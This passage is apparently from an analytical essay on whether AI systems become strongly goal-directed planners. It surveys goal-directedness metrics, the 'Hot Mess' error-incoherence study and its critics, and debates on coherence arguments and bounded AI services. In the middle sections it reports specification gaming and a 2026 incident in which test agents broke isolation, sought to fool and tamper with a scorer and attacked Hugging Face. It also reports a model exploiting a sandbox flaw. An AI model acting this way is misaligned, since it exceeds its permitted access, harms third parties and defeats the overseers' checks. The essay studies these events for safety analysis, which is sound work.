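$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{A-B}{C-B}.$$

Here $A$ is the model's average total reward, $B$ is the average for a policy that acts at random, and $C$ is the highest average that any policy with the model's level of relevant ability could earn. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of that ability.

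Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 18 cm by measuring as carefully as it can. If it actually reaches 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have added to the random average. A weak model that uses its full ability scores 1, so a perfect score doesn't make a system a goal-to-action mapper.

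Working out what a model could have done is difficult. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts, tested the model on each part alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part equally well there. They used four tasks with simulated blocks. In the first, the model had to find the two tallest blocks from inexact measurements. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The fourth combined all of these.

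Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using problems with no more than five blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness even on problems this small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. A single measurement of an 8 cm block was typically off by 0.8 cm, and averaging nine would have cut the error to about 0.27 cm. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

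Other results also showed a gap between ability and goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide what to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance only part of the way to what it could have achieved. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness depends partly on the model, not just the task.

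The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what its training rewarded. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals, which always weigh a goal against saving energy. The researchers also had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so their results provide little evidence about later agents.

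Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent may fail at a task it is pursuing as hard as it can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also probes the agent's internal activity for information about the goal. In its behavioural tests, the agent coped well when the researchers changed the task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

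### Consistent errors and random errors

When a model does something its developers didn't intend, it may be pursuing a different goal, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

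A courier who always arrives ten minutes late has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias, and an error-incoherence of 0. A courier who arrives ten minutes early half the time and ten minutes late the other half has the same average squared error. All of it comes from variance, so the error-incoherence is 1. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be like the courier who is always late.

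Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gives each answer. For software problems, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

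Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, a model's errors were less consistent in the longer half of its attempts than in the shorter half, though its accuracy was about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy an optimiser that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

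Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Averaging $E$ attempts makes a model steadier by cutting its variance to $1/E$ of the original. If squared bias is 20 and variance is 80, averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to 5, so total error falls from 100 to 25 and error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. But an agent that acts in the world often can't undo its actions and try again, so Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for many real tasks.

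### What the Hot Mess results imply for stronger systems

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would be almost completely incoherent by this measure, although it would hardly ever go wrong. A rock would be perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. So high error-incoherence doesn't show that a powerful system would be bad at achieving its goals.

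RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. The smallest networks in the optimiser test had a large bias because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming at something else, so their results can't show how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

The paper also argues that optimisers are extremely rare among all possible systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect AIs to become optimisers without considerable effort. RobertM answers with Claude's reply that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, but training produces them. AI companies are putting considerable effort into building agents that can work reliably for a long time.

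A member of Hägele's team agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team member said the group had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" and says the effect of scale depends on the experiment.

Even the finding about long reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one, whoever is reasoning. The extra variance would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and would need different remedies.

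A commenter on RobertM's post argued that capable things can be incoherent in a looser sense. The commenter's example was Google, whose parts probably work together less well now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. The commenter thought the same could be true of AI and didn't find this reassuring, since a badly coordinated system could still overpower people if it were capable enough.

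The experiments are therefore decent evidence that models from 2025 became less predictable on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether later models would too.

### Agents that finish and stop

By early 2026, coding agents could handle long tasks well. In a conversation with Byrnes that February, Shapira described giving an agent a job that would have taken him "an entire focused weekend" and getting it back half an hour later. He was more surprised that the agent then stopped and waited for another instruction.

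He had expected it would be hard to safely ask an AI even to make a cup of coffee, because working on any task would lead it to "go hardcore optimize the universe". He now thought people had found a way to build very useful agents that do what they are told, and that this had been easier than he expected. He called this a slight update, since he and Byrnes both still feared a later kind of AI.

This contradicts one prediction of instrumental convergence. If it applied strongly to these agents, they would have a reason to avoid stopping, since staying in operation helps with most goals. One explanation is that training rewards an agent for completing a task but not for continuing afterwards, so it learns to stop when the work is done. That would fit Pope's account well, but it wouldn't settle what happens when an agent can't complete its task.

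### Old tricks and new ones

Developers have long known that reinforcement learning can produce agents that score well without doing what anyone wanted, a problem researchers call specification gaming. The boat that circled for points and the agent with a bucket on its head are both examples. In 2017, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to turn the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The project that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip also produced a robot hand that hovered between the camera and a ball, so the people judging the video thought it was holding the ball.

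Training found these tricks by trial and error. A language model that reasons before it acts can come up with a trick during a single task, even one it never tried in training.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

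OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype not intended for release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

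METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, although early reports said that they had broken in to steal answers. The agents believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, so they began looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

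METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
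| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

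### Two readings of the same conduct

Shapira could point out that this closely resembles a general planner finding means to an end. The agents had different tasks but converged on the same intermediate aims of gaining information, credentials and computing infrastructure. Some compared plans explicitly, which is very close to a search from goals to actions carried out in words. For example, one agent had prepared a way to tamper with the scoring of its own task. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its run, so it removed the tampering before submitting.

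One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* described the agents as "backchaining from a not especially interesting goal". The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had given them a hostile objective.

Another commenter put more weight on the test itself, in which the agents had instructions to hack and many had tasks that nobody could complete. Researchers often use impossible tasks to provoke this kind of cheating. OpenAI has also said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If some of them scored better as a result, training could have strengthened the habit before July. Pope could then say that the agents were repeating what had worked before.

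Other details fit a careful planner less well. Agents often joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. One wrote "Task impossible, peers doing it" before deciding to continue. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. This looks odd for a system that cares only about its own score, although several volunteers reasoned that their tasks were already hopeless and they had little to lose.

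Both readings can be largely right. The agents may have acquired their aim from training on scored tasks and used general reasoning to find the means. This would fit what Pope told Shapira in 2023, that the data determine what a system uses its consequentialism for. But it would be little comfort to Pope, because these agents learned something from their training that their developers did not mean to teach.

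The readings suggest different remedies. If the behaviour comes mainly from habits, developers could greatly reduce it by removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding cheating. If it comes mainly from planning, a hard enough task of another kind might produce similar behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving the same model solvable tasks, hopeless tasks, and tasks with no mention of a score. METR couldn't do so because it had no way to run the main model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack.

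METR had asked for this kind of inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to trace the motives behind serious incidents back to training. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

In the July break-in, hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days. The Hot Mess study could not measure this kind of behavior because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which the training objective roughly matched what people wanted. They warned that if an objective is badly specified, systematic errors could come to dominate as models improve, because the models would get better at pursuing that objective.

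Individual agents were still erratic. Some crashed their own runs, and others made confident but wrong predictions. But the agents shared their results, and when one agent's experiment ended its run, the others warned each other not to repeat it. Sharing results this way corrects errors somewhat like averaging does, without any agent having to undo an action. Long tasks may make a single agent less predictable without making a large group less predictable.

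### How rare such oversteps are

Anthropic's monitoring of its model Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more reassuring. The company reports that the model overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. An outside tester did see the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this incident as low severity. But an overstep can do harm even when the agent has no independent goal, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also mostly trying to pass their tasks.

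Small rates of overstepping also add up when companies run many agents. If agents overstep in one of every 10,000 completions, a million completions would contain about a hundred oversteps. The oversteps might also come in clusters, because agents that can communicate influence one another. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and when the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack.

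## Whether AI development leads towards a general planner

Rare oversteps would matter more if each generation of AI pursued its goals harder than the last, as Shapira expects it to. In the 2023 debate, he told Pope that he cared little about the next few steps after today's language models, because many paths lead to a general planner. He called the region around such a planner "a big, dangerous black hole". In his view, a company might reach it through ordinary training, or one terrorist might reach it by modifying open-source code.

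In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a changing system ends up in the same state, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A toy version of Shapira's claim uses a number $x$ for how close AI is to a general planner, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully):

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(x-\theta).$$

If the threshold $\theta$ is 0.2, AI at 0.1 drifts back towards 0, while AI at 0.3 moves on towards 1. Nobody has measured $x$ or $\theta$, but the formula separates two disputed questions, how hard it is to cross the threshold and what pushes AI onwards after that. Shapira named two sources of this push. Developers with a partly working planner will be tempted to improve it, and a system that can modify itself may make itself more consistent and better at achieving goals.

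Pope denied that anyone would build a planner by accident or that it would outperform the alternatives. He first said that nobody could even get into such a basin, then corrected this to "very difficult". He also argued that the terrorist would have little computing power, while people who did not want to die would have aligned AIs with perhaps a million times as much and would easily win. That argument doesn't cover a large company that builds a planner because planners are profitable.

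### Demand for AI that acts

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that they will be profitable. Customers do not want good advice about a route, he points out, but to arrive without driving. A person who approves every action also slows the system down. If AI makes a share $p$ of a job $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

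Suppose a job takes an hour, including ten minutes a person spends checking the result. If an AI does the other fifty minutes of work a hundred times as fast, the total falls to ten and a half minutes, so the whole job gets done less than six times as fast. Without the check, it would take half a minute. As AI improves, checking takes up a larger share of the total time.

Human checking can also stop helping. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, and later they chose among the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from human checking in other fields, but expects the pressure to remain.

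Events have favoured Gwern on this point. AI companies now sell agents that work for hours without approval, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that companies do this because users want such agents. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a command called "/goal", though one user, Solmaz (2026), remarked that "/loop" would be a more literal name for what the feature does.

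Some incentives favour weaker goal-directedness, though. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out that if strong maximisers tend to do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their users will suffer some of that damage. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to favour a middling degree of goal-directedness. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising anything.

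A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let a system with goal-directedness $g$ be worth $bg - cg^2$ to its user, where $b$ measures the benefits and $c$ the side effects. The user does best at

$$g = \frac{b}{2c}.$$

If half of the side effects fall on other people, the user counts only half of $c$ and chooses twice as much goal-directedness. Safety research that halves $c$ also leads the user to double $g$. Total damage in this example is $cg^2$, so it doubles after such research. The market does stop at some level of goal-directedness, as Grace says, but that level rises as agents become easier to control, and a market can't respond to a disaster that nobody survives.

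Byrnes thinks there is demand for much more than agents that do everyday work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he describes a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can invent new sciences and industries as humanity has done, and he expects somebody to keep trying until they succeed. (The world economy now produces about a hundred trillion dollars a year.) This demand is a good reason to expect people to try, but it is weaker evidence of what they will find. People have wanted a cure for ageing for centuries and still don't have one. His conclusion that the successful design will be a ruthless planner rests on his separate argument that only consequentialism could produce such inventions.

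A tool AI's own advice might add to the demand for agents. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool AI that is told to find the best plan using its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan, so its honest advice could be to let it act.

### Would an AI make itself more consistent?

Shapira's other proposed pressure towards a general planner is self-modification. People usually support this idea with coherence arguments, which are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of some score.

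An agent can lose money if its preferences run in a circle. Suppose a parcel planner prefers the truck to the courier, the courier to the cyclist and the cyclist to the truck, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with the cyclist, pays to switch to the courier, pays again for the truck, and pays a third time to get the cyclist back. It is now back where it started, but three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that noticed the loss would have a reason to change its preferences.

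Getting from there to expected utility takes more than removing circles. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s gives four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet:

- Completeness: of any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
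- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: roughly, no option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be outweighed.

An agent meets all four of the theorem's conditions if and only if its choices maximise the expected value of some score. The theorem doesn't show that an agent which breaks a condition will lose anything. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), where he examines the theorems that AI safety researchers cite and finds that none proves what the researchers claim.

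The claim could still be true, because there are money-pump arguments for the conditions themselves. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends these arguments at length. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume it.

Completeness requires more than being able to choose between any two options. It also rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a preferential gap.

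In the money pump for gaps, the owner starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Both trades are permissible because the owner has no preference between the options, yet the owner has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the owner then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Following this rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The agent can therefore keep its gaps and avoid pumps of this kind.

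Thornley's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that a competent agent must maximise expected utility. But it is less reassuring about safety than one might hope, because an agent with a few gaps in its preferences can still plan well, gather resources and want something harmful. A perfect maximiser can also be harmless, if its utility depends only on whether it translates the next sentence correctly.

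In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) had defended the weaker conclusion that inconsistency gives a system some reason to change. Her later essay adds that such a force has a finite strength, which nobody has measured, and may not push in any particular direction. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that most corrections would go better than this, but she isn't sure.

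A system also has to be able to notice and repair its inconsistencies. Grace describes a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably for years without becoming more consistent, because none of its reflexes leads it to examine itself. A language model that can read and rewrite its own instructions is a much better candidate for this kind of self-repair.

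### Planning as a skill for every task

Training might build a planner even if nobody asked for one and no system rewrote itself. As Wentworth argued, planning helps with so many tasks that a single search can be more compact than a list of habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network needs 10 units of capacity to learn separate habits for each task, while a shared planner needs 200 units once and 2 more per task. For 20 tasks, the habits need less capacity, at 200 units against 240, but for 100 tasks the planner needs much less, at 400 against 1,000. Training could therefore begin to favor a planner as the range of tasks broadens, even if it doesn't in narrow systems.

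Gwern argues further that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose every point on a line is red to the left of some boundary and blue to the right. A learner that receives random examples needs around a thousand to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. One that chooses its own examples needs only about ten, because it can halve the uncertainty each time. Similarly, a data set of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a robot learning to grip has to try its best guess, see the result and improve on it.

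This argument is strong for some kinds of action but weak for general planning. Most of Gwern's examples involve a network that chooses which part of a picture to examine, which data to train on or how long to compute. A program that picks the next photograph to label doesn't need to plan for the world outside its data set.

In *Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI* (2023), Shapira argues that AI will converge on systems that accept any goal, much as computing converged on general-purpose chips, which can run any program. The 1976 arcade game Breakout ran on circuits built for that game alone. Manufacturers later replaced such circuits with general-purpose chips, and now even an electric toothbrush contains one. Shapira expects a similar shift in AI because so many human tools are "clumsy ways to steer the future". He compares judging AI by today's language models to judging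 the future of computing by Breakout in 1976.

An engineer replied that general-purpose chips succeeded because they were cheap and reliable, and that nobody will give an unreliable AI control of an important product. The engineer had seen a water heater whose designer added a fuse in case the chip failed while the heat was on. Shapira answered that the fuse would have been worthwhile with a simpler circuit too, and that he expected general AI to become at least as reliable as narrow AI.

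The analogy is also weak because general hardware became universal while most of its uses stayed narrow. The chip in the toothbrush could run any program, but it runs only one. Similarly, companies now use one large language model for thousands of jobs that once needed separate systems, but this doesn't require giving the model an open-ended goal for each job.

Ngo's starting point in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* is that AI has met several of its "grand challenges", such as chess, using far less general systems than people had expected to need.

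### Many services instead of one planner

The most detailed alternative to Shapira's end point comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and together they can do anything people want done.

He uses translation as his example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is still to turn one text into another. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something else lowers its score. Strong optimisation would then keep the system focused on its task, whereas Shapira expects such optimisation to produce wider ambitions.

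The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services. Separate tools can design, test and improve other tools, so AI can speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler concludes that self-modifying general agents "offer no compelling value", since customers could already get everything such an agent would provide from the services. He also uses Shapira's image of a basin of attraction. He thinks the drive for resources and survival comes from goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, and that high intelligence alone does not put a system in that basin.

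Ngo, who discussed the report with Drexler, set out the main objections in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). Many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so it may be more efficient to put those faculties in one system. He also thought that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

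Ngo worried most about the service that would direct all the others through long projects. It would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, so it would look much like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo also expected competition to remove people from decisions. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, a company has little reason to employ one, and its owners may tell the whole system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous but thinks it less likely than Ngo does, because strategic decisions leave people time to weigh advice and the high stakes give them a reason to keep control.

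Neither of them foresaw how AI companies would build their products. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written in 2023, points out that Drexler left out foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Readers disagreed about whether this refuted him. One argued that every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, so they would act as one if they ever pursued a goal. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was still "just a bounded service", and that nobody had yet seen its copies coordinate.

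The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated, although each had a bounded task with a definite end. Drexler could answer that his services have bounded resources as well as bounded tasks, and that OpenAI had failed to enforce the isolation it intended. He had also warned that services might behave like an agent when they interact. But the episode shows that a bounded task doesn't by itself limit the methods a system uses. It also weakens his hope that AI systems will check one another, at least when they are closely related.

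Drexler thought people would probably build general agents eventually unless somebody prevented it, partly because so many want to. He also saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. His disagreement with Shapira is largely about the order of events. He expected advanced services to arrive first and help people control whatever came later.

### Whether mild models are evidence

Shapira thinks the mild behaviour of today's AI does not settle the matter, because "we're not living in the convergent endgame yet". Byrnes likewise says current language models are "no evidence either way" about the superintelligence he fears. Nobody thinks a harmless computer-controlled opponent in a shooting game shows that superintelligence would be harmless, because the warnings are about systems that can autonomously reshape the world as people do, but better. If a current model lacks that ability,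 its good behaviour shows only that developers have not yet built such a system.

This argument is correct about the end point. To refute the warnings, a critic has to argue that a system could have the full ability without the danger, and citing a chatbot doesn't do that. But Shapira also claims that AI development is drawn towards a general planner, and a basin of attraction should affect systems that are still on their way in.

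How much mild behaviour counts depends on what each side expected. Suppose someone gives Shapira's claim even odds, and thinks that agents as useful and obedient as those of early 2026 had a 90% chance of appearing if he is wrong but only a 50% chance if he is right. Seeing them should lower the probability that he is right to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 36\%.$$

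If both chances were 90%, it would stay at 50%. Shapira had expected trouble from much simpler agents, so he was right to change his mind slightly. Someone who had always expected mild behaviour until the last moment has no reason to do so, but can't treat the Hugging Face attack as confirmation either. Bad behaviour in current models can make the claim more probable only if good behaviour would make it less probable.

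Grace's essay suggests more useful evidence by describing what the world would look like if the forces towards goal-directedness were weak. In that world, companies would have no trouble building AI that isn't an agent, and most customers would want such systems. Training would never produce an agent unexpectedly, and nobody would observe an inconsistent AI making itself more consistent. Her guess about customers already looks doubtful. The Sokoban network counts a little against her guess about training, since it learned to plan without being designed to, though only within one game.

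Researchers could test self-correction directly by giving an agent mildly inconsistent preferences and letting it edit its own instructions over many tasks. Only some runs would include trades that exploit the inconsistency. If the preferences became consistent only when the agent was losing money, ordinary training would explain the change. If they became consistent even without such trades, and more quickly in more capable models, that would support Shapira's claim.

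Pope's claim that the planner would be no more capable is testable too. Developers could give the same hard projects to a single long-running agent and to a set of bounded services, with the same underlying model and the same budget. If the single agent did better by a margin that grew with the length of the project, that would count against Pope and Drexler. If the services did as well even on projects that last for months, companies would have little reason to move further towards a general planner.

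Byrnes's sealed box would be the hardest test to run but the most relevant to his version of the claim. If models in the box made centuries' worth of discoveries and still treated one another decently, nobody could dismiss the result by saying the models weren't capable enough. None of the other results could refute a claim that developers will eventually arrive at a ruthless planner if it includes no date and no signs to look for along the way.
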